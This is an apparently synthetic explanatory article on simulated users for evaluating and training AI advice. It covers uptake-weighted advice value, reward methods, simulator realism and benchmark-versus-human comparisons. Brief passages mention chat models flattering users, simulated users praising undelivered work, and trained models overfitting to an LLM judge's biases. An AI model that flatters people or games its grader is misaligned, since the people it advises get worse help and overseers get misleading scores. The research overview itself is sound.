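# Simulated users for evaluating and training AI advice

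## Why advice is tested on simulated users

A simulated user, or user simulator, is a language model (a program that generates text) that plays the part of a person talking to an AI system. The AI system is usually a language model too, so two models write to each other and no person takes part. Developers use these conversations to test AI systems and, increasingly, to train them.

A person who asks an AI system whether to leave a job, or what to do about a sore back, may follow the advice, follow part of it, ignore it or do the opposite. This response is called uptake, and advice does good or harm only through it. So besides talking with the system, a simulated user may also have to decide what to do and rate the help it got. The main dispute about the practice is whether these simulated decisions approximate human ones or only reproduce the biases of the model that plays the person.

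For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic sampled 1 million conversations with its chatbot, Claude, and narrowed them to about 639,000 from distinct users. In roughly 6% of these, people asked what they should do in their own lives, mostly about health, work, relationships or money. Anthropic acknowledges that the transcripts cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or how people acted afterwards. Evaluators have tended to score the text itself, and according to *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), most evaluations of AI advice emphasise surface qualities such as fluency and empathy over likely long-term benefit.

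### What a piece of advice is worth

A better score would start from what the person does. Write m for the advice, a for an action the person might take after hearing it, P(a | m) for the probability of that action given the advice, and U(a) for what the action is worth to the person. The value of the advice is then

V(m) = Σₐ P(a | m) × U(a)

*Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) defines the reward for a machine's advice as the average worth of the actions the person might take, weighted by the probability of each. The paper's "adherence level" is the probability that the person adopts a given piece of advice in a given situation.

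Take an invented case. Someone with back pain can do nothing, which is worth 4. Advice A, a demanding exercise programme, is worth 10 to a person who follows it, but only 30% of people do. Advice B, a short daily walk, is worth 7, and 80% follow it. If everyone else does nothing, the values are

A: 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8
B: 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 4 = 6.4

B is the better advice, even though following A leads to a better outcome. If 80% of people follow B, A is the better advice only when more than 40% follow A. If simulated users follow A 90% of the time and B 95% of the time, advising A has a value of 9.4 and advising B a value of 6.85, so a developer who trusts the simulation wrongly picks A.

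A simulated user can follow advice at the right average rate and still rank two pieces of advice wrongly, if it doesn't preserve the difference between advice that people find easy to follow and advice that they find hard. Following A gains 6 points over doing nothing and following B gains 3, so A scores higher whenever people follow it more than half as often as B. People follow A 30% of the time and B 80%, so B is the better advice to give. If the simulated user followed both 55% of the time, which is the true average, A would score 7.3 and B 5.65. If it overstated both true rates by a fifth, to 36% and 96%, B would still score higher, with 6.88 against 6.16.

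Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, prove a more general version of the point for decisions made in sequence. They model a person who follows the recommended plan with probability θ and otherwise falls back on habit. A plan that assumes perfect compliance can then do arbitrarily worse than the person's old habits, even when deviations are rare, because its early steps may help only if the person also follows the later ones. Compliance is often far from perfect. In one field experiment they cite, merchants overrode a tool's recommendations 71.24% of the time.

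The sum also has to include people who follow the advice only partly. Suppose 20% of the people who hear advice A start the programme, overdo it and stop, ending up with a value of 1, while 50% do nothing. The value of A falls from 5.8 to 5.2. A model that only answers "yes" or "no" to advice cannot represent this loss.

Higher uptake is also not always better. Advice worth 1 that 90% of people follow has a value of 1.3, which is much worse than saying nothing. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, treat overreliance (accepting wrong outputs or delegating when one should not) and underreliance (ignoring good outputs) as opposite failures, and they define reliance by what people do rather than the trust they feel. In their model, Chen and colleagues let the machine stay silent and give it a small fixed penalty each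 time it speaks, so that it speaks only where the expected gain makes up for the penalty. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) studies a similar choice with people who sorted images and emails, and its learned policy for showing advice brought more benefit when participants followed the advice.

The other half of the formula, U(a), is often harder to fill in than the probabilities. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that life choices, unlike medical or programming tasks, have no clear benchmark for a correct answer. Experimenters get around this by inventing the person's needs. In the shopping task in *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the simulated customer has a fixed requirement, so the researchers can calculate how well the final choice serves the customer's needs (the true utility) and compare it with the customer's stated satisfaction. This method is limited to needs that are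 simple enough to write down.

### Late outcomes and luck

Even a developer who could observe every outcome would struggle to tell what caused it. A person might exchange eight messages with an adviser about quitting a job, quit, and be better off six months later. A question about savings in the adviser's second reply may have made the difference, or the fifth reply may have contained an error that the sixth corrected. The person may also have already decided to quit, or the new employer may simply have had a good year.

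In *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) describe the credit-assignment problem as learning, from a finite amount of experience, how much an action influenced an outcome. They trace it to a 1961 paper by Marvin Minsky. When feedback is late and noisy, a lucky result is hard to tell from a good decision. Advice adds a complication that a board game lacks, because the result also depends on what another person freely chooses to do after the adviser has finished.

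The back-pain example shows roughly how many people a test on real users can require. Suppose a developer gives advice A to one group and advice B to another, and wants the usual 80% chance of detecting the true difference of 0.6 points at a 5% error rate. If only uptake varies, each group needs about 200 people. If chance also affects each person's result, with a standard deviation of 5 points, each group needs about 1,300. These numbers are for a single comparison between two fixed messages, and the developer must follow each person until their result is known.

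Training an adviser takes many such comparisons. Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 for each of their advice tasks, all from a simulated user. Simulated users are cheaper and faster than real ones, and Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) add in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* that nobody has to talk to an undertrained model. This matters a good deal for advice, because the surest way to find out that a recommendation is bad is to let someone act on it. Liang and colleagues also simulated the consequences of the advice, citing the material and ethical difficulty of exposing real people to real consequences.

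Simulated users also make tests repeatable. A developer can test ten versions of an adviser on the same simulated person, with the same problem and opening message. A real person who has heard one version's advice can't respond to the next version as if they hadn't heard it. These advantages all disappear if there is a large sim-to-real gap, meaning a difference between results with simulated users and results with people.

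### How a simulated conversation trains an adviser

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a numerical score called the reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that scored well. Work on simulated users often uses a few terms from reinforcement learning for language models.

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards the answers that people prefer when they compare or rate its output.
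- A reward model is a second model that learns from those human judgements to give any new answer a numerical score.
- Proximal policy optimization (PPO) raises the reward in limited steps, by capping how much credit a single update can earn for moving away from the previous version of the model.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the trained model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.
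- Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has the model answer the same prompt several times and rewards each attempt according to how it compares with the group's average.

In all of these, the score can come from an LLM judge instead of a person. An LLM judge is a language model that grades a reply or a whole conversation, usually against written criteria. Anthropic used one to train Claude to flatter less when giving relationship advice. Claude wrote two responses to each invented scenario, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well each followed the company's written principles. The new models flattered less, though Anthropic says it cannot tell how much of the drop came from this training. Suh and colleagues had two LLM judges score each complete simulated conversation, called a rollout, from 0 to 10 and used the average as the reward. They used different judges for the final evaluation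 because a trained model can overfit to a judge's biases.

GRPO shows how crude the credit can be. Its score for rollout k is

Aₖ = (Rₖ − mean of the group) / spread of the group

where Rₖ is the rollout's reward. Suppose an adviser has four conversations with the same simulated user and the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.5, the spread (standard deviation) is 0.5, and the scores are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Every word that the adviser wrote in the first conversation then receives +1, including any mistake it made and later took back. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) describes exactly this flattening, in which useful questions, errors and repairs all get the same credit. The same formula gives zero to everyone when the four rewards are equal. If a simulated user accepts every recommendation, a reward for acceptance is the same in every rollout, and the adviser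 learns nothing from it about what makes advice easy to follow.

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that PPO can assign credit more finely because it usually trains an additional model to estimate, word by word, how well things are going. Those estimates can accumulate error over a long conversation, according to *MICA* (2026), a paper on emotional-support dialogue. Trying several alternatives at every point would be cleaner but quickly takes too much computation, since four alternatives at each of five replies make 1,024 conversations. Much of the research on multi-turn rewards, which score a reply by how the conversation or its consequences turn out, looks for methods that need less computation.

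In reinforcement learning, the environment is whatever responds to the learner, such as the rules and the opponent in a board game. In conversation, it is the user. Suh and colleagues formalize the user as the transition function, the rule that turns the conversation so far and the adviser's latest reply into the next state of the conversation. An adviser in training therefore encounters only the situations that its simulated user produces. For example, if that user never loses patience, the adviser gets no practice with impatient people.

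### Three jobs, three ways to fail

A model acting as a simulated user can write the user's messages, make the user's decision, give the rating, or do any combination of these. Liang and colleagues had one simulated human do all three. It talked to a shopping chatbot, chose one of three products or none, and rated the service. It gave the rating either straight after the conversation (foresight feedback) or after the simulated outcome of the purchase (hindsight feedback).

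Other designs separate writing messages from rating answers. In Suh and colleagues' design, the simulated user only writes messages, and judges do the rating with access to the user's underlying goal, which the AI system never sees. Nobody there decides whether to act on an answer, so the reward doesn't reflect whether advice is followed. *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (2026) assigns separate models to an "Advisee", an "Advisor" and an "Auditor". It first tests four models as the Advisee to see which keeps most faithfully to a given psychological profile, since otherwise a difference between advisers might only be noise from the simulated advisee. *MIMESIS* (2026) scores the simulated user's output separately from the trained agent's success at the task, and *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) compares the simulator's own ratings with an outside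 judge's as a source of reward.

A simulated user can fail at writing messages, making decisions or rating advice while doing the other two well. A simulated patient might give its age, diagnosis and medication in its first message, so that the adviser never has to ask, and then decide and rate as a real patient would. Another might write like a tired person with a sore back and then agree to an hour of exercise every morning, which is the error that turned 5.8 into 9.4. A third might write and decide realistically but give top marks to a fluent plan it did not follow. Checking all three jobs requires messages people wrote, choices they made after advice, and ratings they gave.

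A developer who has only one of these can easily mistake success at one job for success at all three. The risk is greatest when one model does all three jobs. If training has made the model favor confident prose, it will tend both to accept confident advice and to rate it highly. Its decision and its rating will then seem to confirm each other, even though both come from the same bias.

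## How a language model is made to act as a user

Dialogue researchers built simulated users long before language models could hold a conversation. The 2018 survey *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* describes a popular design from 2009, in which a program picks a random goal, such as booking two cinema tickets, and keeps an agenda of what it still has to say. The goal is hidden from the dialogue system. The survey also warns that a system trained to suit one simulator may fail with another simulator or with people.

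### Writing the part

Today the cheapest simulated user is a role-playing simulator, an ordinary chat model with written instructions to behave like a person who wants help. Its instructions still begin with a goal that the adviser cannot see. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) settled on a short summary of what the user wants, without the specifics. Without a goal, a developer cannot steer the conversation towards the task under test, but if the instructions spell out every detail, the simulator only repeats them.

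The developer then adds private facts, which the simulated user should reveal only if the adviser asks. These let the developer test whether an adviser asks good questions, but the model has to keep track of what it has already said. In *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues, 2026), ten language models played patients with breathing problems. Each model received a patient profile, the ten latest messages and a record of what the patient had and had not disclosed. The program updated this record after every four of the clinician's turns.

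The prompt usually goes on to give a persona (age, job, temperament), some instructions on style, and then a rule for stopping. Real people can end a conversation by leaving, but the model needs a marker it can write to end one. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) allowed their simulators to use the marker only after the fourth turn and cut off every conversation after the tenth. Limits like these keep a test affordable, but they leave out users who would have given up after two replies.

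Part of the work is keeping the model in the user's role. Liu and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT models did this better when the researchers swapped the labels in the conversation history, so that the simulated user's earlier messages appeared as the assistant's. Google's Gemma 3 needed a different arrangement. It also began every message with "Okay", which the researchers deleted automatically.

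Put together, an invented prompt for the person with back pain might read:

> You are Dana, 46, a warehouse supervisor. Your lower back has hurt for three weeks and you want to know whether to see a doctor. The pain began after a fall at work; mention this only if asked. You are tired and write short, casual messages. When you have your answer, write END.

A chat model tends to open with something like this:

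> Hi there! I've been dealing with lower back pain for about three weeks now, and I'm wondering whether I should see a doctor or give it more time. I work as a warehouse supervisor, so I'm on my feet a lot. Any guidance would be greatly appreciated!

The reply doesn't reveal the fall, but it is longer than instructed and mentions a job that nobody asked about. Someone with the same problem might type "lower back killing me 3 weeks now, dr or wait?"

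The invented reply is 47 words long, not far from what researchers measure. In *AutoSim* (2026), a study of simulated search users, a chat model averaged 37.5 words per message, while real users averaged 12.8. In *RealUserSim*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o the goal of a student who had typed an unpunctuated request containing "can u". GPT-4o's version opened with "Hi there! I'm looking to understand more about the roles of government".

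### Why chat models make odd users

Companies train chat models to give complete, well-organised answers without mistakes. Naous and colleagues argue that these habits persist when the model plays the user. In one of their tests, the simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replies that it doesn't know and asks for the answer. A person who had just asked the question would be unlikely to know the answer. GPT-4o stayed in the user's role only 39% of the time and otherwise offered an answer to its own question. The smaller GPT-4o-mini stayed in role 80% of the time.

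Naous and colleagues conclude from results like this that better assistants make worse simulators. Their conclusion rests on a few pairs of models from 2024, and newer results are more mixed. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 reacted to answers more realistically than GPT-4o-mini, but it wrote 659 words per conversation, compared with 418 for GPT-4o-mini and 150 for real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found that more capable models were no more faithful. General capability does not seem to make simulators more realistic, but the evidence that it makes them less realistic is weaker.

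A language model trained to be helpful cooperates too much when it acts as a user. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026), simulated users called a package "perfect" even though the assistant had not delivered the image files they asked for. Another simulated user did the assistant's debugging for it.

Chat models also know too much for the role. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites earlier work in which simulated participants answered questions more accurately than people and role-played characters revealed knowledge they should not have had. This is a problem for testing advice because a model trained on medical textbooks can recognise that a fall matters in a case of back pain, and may mention it before the adviser asks.

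### Real openings and written personas

Developers can make a simulated user more realistic in several ways, most of which need more data from people. The method they choose also affects any assistant they train with the simulator, an effect Suh and colleagues measured.

A simple fix is to take the first message from a real conversation and have the model continue as the user. This needs only a log of opening messages, and it keeps the typos and omissions of the original. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* starts from real conversation openings so that simulated and real users face the same situation. From the next message on, however, the model has to make up why the person asked and what they have already tried, and it tends to return to its own style.

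Showing the model more real text does not necessarily make it a more realistic user. *AutoSim* gave its simulator examples of real, terse messages and then trained a classifier to tell real sessions from simulated ones. The classifier's AUC was 0.94, meaning it rated a random real session as more human than a random simulated one 94% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The simulated sessions were no harder to detect than those produced without the examples, and no other change to the prompt brought the AUC below 0.85.

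Written personas need no data, since a developer or another model can make them up. But chat models tend to overplay them. When Liu and colleagues replaced "a human user" with a persona written for the task, such as a newly diagnosed diabetic, GPT-5.2 went from 659 to 2,102 words per conversation. The simulated users also talked about their relationships, pasts and plans much more than real users did.

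Zhu and colleagues call a similar effect "directive amplification". A model told to play an angry customer may add stage directions such as sniffling, or make a neatly structured series of demands that no angry person would write. They tested this by removing the style directives from the simulated customers' instructions in τ-bench, a customer-service test in which an AI system handles requests to an airline or a shop. The AI system then solved 19 more of the 114 shop tasks when GPT-4o played the customer, but only 2 more when GPT-5 did. On the airline tasks, the average hardly changed. So the same sentence about a customer's mood can make a test much harder or barely harder, depending on which model plays the customer.

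Their remedy is to copy personas from real people. They took 21,637 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, and had GPT-4o write a manual for each of about 7,300 users. A manual contains up to 15 commands, such as using "hmm" or "ahh" to show hesitation, each with examples from the person's own messages. The examples show the model how strongly to express a trait, since commands alone can lead it to caricature the person.

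To test the manuals, Zhu and colleagues re-enacted 600 real conversations and asked an LLM judge whether the simulated and real users matched on five aspects of behaviour. The match rate rose from 24.2% without a manual to 45.3% with one. Both averages include technical knowledge, on which the simulators matched the real users 93% of the time with or without a manual. On the other four aspects, the rate rose from about 7% to 33%. With a manual, it was lowest for writing style, at 26%. GPT-4o wrote the manuals, played the users and the assistant, and judged the results, so the judge may have missed the same features of real behaviour that the simulator missed.

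Other researchers also build simulated users from conversations. *Know You First and Be You Better* (2025) infers a user's profile from a conversation and then tries to rebuild the conversation from it. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) compresses a conversation into a learned numerical code and translates the code back into persona commands, so its method can generate new users as well as copy the ones in its data.

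### Labels that give away the ending

Profiles drawn from a finished conversation can contain information about how it ended, and *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) shows the problem this causes. Suppose a shop's assistant recommended two products equally often, and 80% of people who were recommended product 1 bought it, compared with 20% for product 0. Half of the conversations ended in a purchase, so a researcher who labels users by outcome gives half of the simulated users the label "buys". If a new assistant recommends only product 1, the real purchase rate would rise to 80%, but the simulated rate would stay at 50% because each simulated user's label already determines the outcome.

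The same mistake is easy to make with advice. If a simulated user is labelled "follows advice", it will follow whatever the adviser writes, so a good adviser and a bad one get the same score. The label "easily frustrated" is a subtler case, since the person in the log may have become frustrated only because the old assistant was useless. Tennenholtz and colleagues also prove that the mismatch compounds from turn to turn when the new assistant behaves differently from the old one, even if the simulator writes perfect text.

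Three fixes have been proposed. The developer can describe the user only by what was true before the conversation, such as low patience. The simulator can update the user's mood at each turn, based on the conversation so far, or the developer can train the simulator with information about the particular assistant it will talk to. The first fix is the easiest to apply to a role-playing simulator, because it only changes the prompt.

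### Training on what people wrote

A fine-tuned simulator is a model that a developer has trained further on real users' messages. *AutoSim* failed to fix its simulator by prompting, but closed much of the gap by changing the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Naous and colleagues trained UserLM on about 344,000 English conversations from WildChat. Chat training normally teaches a model to predict the assistant's replies, but UserLM learned to predict each user message from the user's goal and the conversation so far. After the assistant's final reply, it learned to predict a marker meaning that the user had left.

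UserLM started as a base model, which had learned to continue text but had not been trained as an assistant. Starting from a chat model gave worse results. The table compares the larger version of UserLM, which has 8 billion parameters, with GPT-4o in the role of a user.

| Test | GPT-4o as user | UserLM-8b | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words across first messages | 74.4% | 94.6% | 94.0% |
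| AI detector's confidence that a human wrote the message | 3.3% | 80.2% | 90.2% |
| Stays in the user's role | 38.9% | 94.0% | not measured |
| Keeps to its goal when the assistant suggests another topic | 71.0% | 94.7% | not measured |
| Ends the conversation where the real user did (F1 score, 100 is perfect) | 1.4 | 63.5 | not measured |

Naous and colleagues had to filter out noisy output to use UserLM in full conversations, and Liu and colleagues, following the same recommendations, rejected any message shorter than 3 words or longer than 25. With these filters, UserLM wrote 90 words per conversation, compared with 150 for real users, and its vocabulary was much poorer. Real applicants mention past clients or coworkers when they ask for help with job applications, but UserLM did not. UserLM's goals came from summaries that GPT-4o wrote after reading each complete conversation, so they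 may include some wishes that the assistant's replies had prompted.

Fine-tuning rewards the model for the exact words that one person wrote, although the same person could have written many other things. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, use a looser target. An LLM judge sees some of a person's earlier messages and two candidates for the next one, the real message and the simulator's. It gives a score s from 1, if the real message seems more likely to be the person's, to 7, if the simulator's does. The reward is

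r = (min(s, 5) − 1) / 6

If the judge can't tell the two apart, s is 4 and the reward is 0.5. The reward is 0.67 for any score of 5 or more, so the simulator gets no extra reward for seeming much more human than the human. The reward is capped because simulators in early experiments did this.

The method needs several conversations from each person. The training uses two collections, chats with AI systems and Reddit discussions, each with just under 1,200 people. In a test, 360 participants chose between a real message and a simulated one. For chats, they picked the simulator's message 57% of the time, compared with 49% for a model with only the initial fine-tuning. For Reddit discussions, the figures were 50% and 41%.

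A perfect imitation would score 50%. At 57%, the simulator's messages match people's idea of a human message slightly better than real messages do, so the cap did not entirely work. The test also covers only one message at a time, inside a real conversation, so a simulator could pass it and still drift over ten turns with a new adviser.

### Matching the person behind the message

In *HumanLM*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) try to match what a person thinks and wants before matching what they write. Their simulator first generates statements about the user's belief, goal, emotion, value, stance or way of communicating, such as "disagree with the policy". An LLM judge scores how well these statements fit the person's real reply, and the scores serve as rewards. The finished simulator generates reasoning about these states before each reply.

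Separate scores help because it is hard to tell from one overall score what to fix. Two simulated replies may get about the same overall score even though one gets a person's sympathy right and their opinion wrong, and the other does the reverse. The data come from 26,000 users of public sites and email, and each person's profile is based on up to 20 of their earlier replies.

HumanLM averaged 13.2 out of 100 on Wu and colleagues' measure of shared content, compared with 9.5 for the same model without the training, a clear gain from a very low base. In a live test, 111 people wrote their own reply to a Reddit post and then compared it with replies from three simulators. HumanLM's reply was the closest for 41.4% of them, against 30.6% and 27.9% for the other two. However, the judge inferred the participants' and Reddit users' beliefs from the text rather than observing them, so the simulator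 cannot learn reasons that people leave unstated.

Another approach improves the description of the user given to the simulator, without changing the simulator itself. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* that a persona made of age, job and interests leaves most behaviour unspecified, so the model fills the gaps with generic or stereotyped behaviour. In their method, a model describes a user from a real conversation and a simulator acts out the description. A judge compares the simulated conversation with the real one and lists what the simulator failed to reproduce, and the model then revises the description.

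One round of revising the description raised the judged similarity from 3.41 to 4.93 out of 10, and ten rounds raised it to 6.10, with most of the gain in the first two. Mehri and colleagues then used 3,200 conversations to train a small model to write the improved description directly. The method needs an existing conversation to describe someone, and a description revised to reproduce that conversation could just copy its details. To reduce this risk, Mehri and colleagues separate the person's task from their general behaviour. The behaviour descriptions also made simulations of new tasks more faithful.

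### Measuring likeness

Many of these results rely on an LLM to judge whether two conversations are alike. Liu and colleagues instead label real and simulated messages by type and compare the proportions. For categories such as praise, complaint and no feedback, they use the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the proportions. If real users praise in 5% of messages, complain in 10% and give no feedback in 85%, and simulated users do so in 40%, 5% and 55%, the distance is (35 + 5 + 30) / 2 = 35 percentage points, so 35% of the simulated messages would have to change category to match the real proportions.

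For feedback, the distance from real users was 45.4 for GPT-4o-mini, 27.5 for GPT-5.2 and 6.7 for UserLM. The chat models gave far too much praise. Some of UserLM's lead comes from its training on WildChat, which also supplied part of Liu and colleagues' test set. A simulator with the right overall proportions can still miss how behaviour varies with the subject. Real users express sadness more often when writing songs or poems than when thinking up brand names, but UserLM didn't reproduce this difference.

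No single number measures how closely a simulated user resembles a person. Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and colleagues compared patients simulated by ten language models with 21 transcripts in which human actors played the patients. The actors spoke 12.9 words per turn. Gemini 2.5 Flash was close, with 13.2, while Mixtral-8x7B wrote 89.7. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was among the closest to the actors in content but wrote at greater length. All ten models used fewer interjections such as "um" than the actors did, and all stayed closer to the clinician's last question. Because the actors were only standing in for patients, even a perfect match would leave some doubt about whether a model talks like a real patient.

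Tests in which people guess who is human are older than chat models. In *Evaluating Conversational Recommender Systems via User Simulation* (2020), 36% of evaluators mistook the best simulator for the real user and another 23% couldn't decide. That simulator was far simpler than a modern language model, which suggests that people don't judge short conversations about a narrow task very strictly.

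*ConvApparel* (Meshi and Goldman, 2026) describes a more demanding set of tests. The team at Google collected over 4,000 conversations in which people shopped for clothes with an AI recommender. Without telling the participants, the researchers gave some a helpful recommender and others one that misread keywords and searched badly. Participants later reported how satisfied, frustrated and likely to buy they had been at each turn.

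The team compared these conversations with those of a role-playing simulator, a simulator that looked up similar human conversations at each turn, and a fine-tuned simulator. A trained classifier recognised nearly all the simulated conversations as simulated, including the fine-tuned simulator's, partly by their flawless grammar. The two simulators with access to human data came much closer to people than the role-playing one on statistics such as message length and the share of recommendations accepted.

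The last test measures how a simulated user reacts to something new. The researchers gave simulators data only from conversations with the helpful recommender and then had them talk to the bad one. The role-playing simulator stayed polite and patient, while the other two became more frustrated and rejected more recommendations, as people had. This is better evidence than a match with old conversations, because advisers change during training and the simulator has to respond sensibly to versions that no person has talked to.

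### From wording to decisions

A simulator can score well on likeness of wording and still make the wrong decisions, because most of the words in a message have nothing to do with the decision. Naous and colleagues measure how well a model predicts real messages by perplexity,

exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p)

where N is the number of words or word pieces and p is the probability that the model gave to each one. Lower is better. Take an invented 20-word message in which a single word, "will" or "won't", settles whether the person follows the advice. Suppose the model gives each of the other 19 words a probability of 0.25. If it gives the deciding word a probability of 0.8, the perplexity is 3.77. If it gives that word 0.2, the perplexity is 4.04. The model has gone from usually right to usually wrong about uptake, and its score is only 7% worse.

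Wu and colleagues found that models they fine-tuned to imitate people's replies copied the tone well but often expressed the opposite opinion. On WildChat conversations, UserLM sounded more like a user than an ordinary chat model with no training as a user, but it scored lower on their measure of how much content a reply shares with what the user had said (2.5 out of 100, compared with 3.9).

A Turing test can similarly miss errors in how often a simulator follows advice. A given person might write either "ok will try that" or "nah not doing that", so a judge who looks for a plausible message should accept either. A simulator could pass every such comparison and still follow advice twice as often as people do.

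Chat logs also rarely show what users decided. Naous and colleagues note that users typically leave without giving explicit feedback, so a log about back pain ends before the person has gone for a walk or stayed on the sofa. A model trained on such logs learns how people ask for advice and end conversations, but has few examples of what they did next. ConvApparel's acceptance rates come closer to recording decisions because they measure responses to recommendations. But the participants were paid to shop as if they meant to buy, and did not have to pay for a jacket they accepted.

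## How well scores from simulated users match scores from people

A simulated test of an adviser starts with a set of cases, each describing a person and a problem. A simulated user plays the person in a conversation with the adviser, an LLM judge grades the conversation, and the developer averages the grades across cases. *DischargeBench* (Jang, Jang et al., 2026) is a test like this for discharge education, in which a nurse or doctor explains to a patient leaving hospital what was wrong, which medicines to take and when to come back.

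The 320 cases come from real hospital records, 20 for each of 16 groups of diseases. Each record supplies the diagnosis, medicines and medical history. The researchers then add a personality (neutral, conscientious, anxious, distrustful or inclined to play things down), a level of education, a level of health literacy, and a good or poor memory for past illnesses. Meta's Llama 3.3 plays the patient. A second model reads each message and corrects the patient if it slips out of character or starts to repeat itself. It never corrects the adviser, because the test measures the adviser.

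The judge goes through a checklist of yes/no questions on six topics, from the diagnosis to the follow-up appointment. Main questions count one point, sub-questions count half a point, and questions that don't apply to the case aren't counted. Suppose six main questions and four sub-questions apply, so the maximum is 8. An adviser that covers five main questions and one sub-question scores 5.5 / 8 = 0.69. The best of the eight models that Jang and colleagues tested averaged 0.70.

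Finally, the simulated patient answers six questions about its own treatment. The researchers first delete the medical details from its instructions, so that it has to rely on what the adviser said. The best adviser model scored 0.72 out of 1, and anxious and distrustful patients scored lower whichever model advised them. But the simulated patient can see the whole conversation when it answers, while a real patient has to remember it. The score is therefore a better measure of whether the adviser explained the plan than of what a patient would remember the next morning. Jang and colleagues call the score a proxy and present the benchmark as a screening step before tests with people.

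### What a test can show without people

A test with simulated users can find faults that are visible in the transcript, such as an adviser never mentioning the warning signs that should bring a patient back to hospital, without comparing the results with those from people. It gives much weaker evidence about how the advice affects the listener.

In *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen*, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Mistral Medium and DeepSeek-V3.2 advised seven simulated people who had just learned that a relative had dementia. GPT-4.1 also played all seven people, following psychological profiles with set levels of traits such as neuroticism and resilience. To check that the profiles came through in conversation, the researchers had four models estimate the traits from the transcripts alone. The estimates correlated with the intended levels at 0.78, compared with 0.41 when the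 researchers left the profile out of the instructions.

Each adviser had one conversation with each simulated person, and GPT-5.4 graded the 28 transcripts. All four advisers wrote 1.8 to 3.3 times as much as the person they were helping, and their messages averaged between about 280 and 590 words. People under acute stress can take in little at once, so messages this long are a fault in any adviser. Mistral Medium also offered solutions too early about four times per conversation, while the others did so once or less. The word ratio depends partly on the simulated user, and people in distress may well write less than GPT-4.1 does, but the length of the advisers' messages is harder to attribute to the simulator.

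To measure emotional change, the judge inferred each simulated person's stress and mood from only their first two and last two messages. Its ratings improved with every adviser, but the improvement did not differ reliably between advisers. The choice of simulated person accounted for 45–56% of the variation, more than the choice of adviser did. The researchers warn that a simulated person may sound calmer because it has picked up the adviser's wording.

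The overall scores, each an average of four parts, were 65.0 for DeepSeek, 59.9 for GPT-4.1, 59.6 for Claude and 34.8 for Mistral. GPT-4.1 and Claude nearly tied overall, but on a scale for crisis-intervention skill Claude scored 31.1 out of 36 and GPT-4.1 scored 22.9. GPT-4.1 made up the difference mainly on the emotional part, where the advisers did not reliably differ. GPT-4.1 also played the people it was advising, so this may partly reflect how a model responds to its own style. Mistral's last place is better supported, because it had the lowest scores for crisis skills and for supporting the person's needs, and the most problematic behaviour.

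### Running the same tasks with people

Researchers can only check simulated scores by giving people the same tasks. Two teams did this in 2026 with the customer-service test τ-bench. On this test, a conversation succeeds if the assistant leaves the company's database in exactly the right state and tells the customer everything the task requires.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first changed only the simulator. With GPT-4o as the assistant, the success rate on 115 τ-bench shop tasks was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer who switched simulators between two tests could mistake a difference of almost nine points for an improvement in the assistant. Newer models may also have seen the τ-bench tasks in training, so the higher score with Sonnet 4.5 does not show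 that it simulates customers better.

For the comparison with people, the researchers chose 18 shop tasks at six levels of difficulty, based on how many times out of five GPT-4o succeeded when it acted as both assistant and customer. They recruited nine groups of people in the US, India, Kenya and Nigeria, eight with about 40 people and one with 22. Each person did four tasks with the same assistant.

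The assistant succeeded in 45.2% of its conversations with US participants, compared with 50% in the simulated runs. The two figures are close only because larger errors in opposite directions cancel out. The assistant succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had always failed with the simulated customer, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%.

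To keep such errors from cancelling, Seshadri and colleagues use the expected calibration error,

ECE = Σᵢ wᵢ × |humanᵢ − simulatedᵢ|

where humanᵢ and simulatedᵢ are the success rates at difficulty level i and wᵢ is that level's share of the human conversations. The gaps at the two levels above are 30.8 and 21.0 points, which average 25.9. Over all six levels, the error for US participants is 15.1 points.

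Some of this error comes from how the researchers sorted the tasks. If the assistant solves a task 20% of the time, it has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of failing five times in a row, which would class the task as "impossible". A second round of simulated runs would therefore also have produced some successes on the "impossible" tasks. People's results also vary. In the second τ-bench study, different groups of participants were 8.1 points apart on a similar measure, so an error of 8 points is a fairer target for a simulator than zero.

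### Who the simulated user resembles

The size of the error also depends on which people the simulator stands in for.

| Participants | Assistant's success rate | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| US, Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
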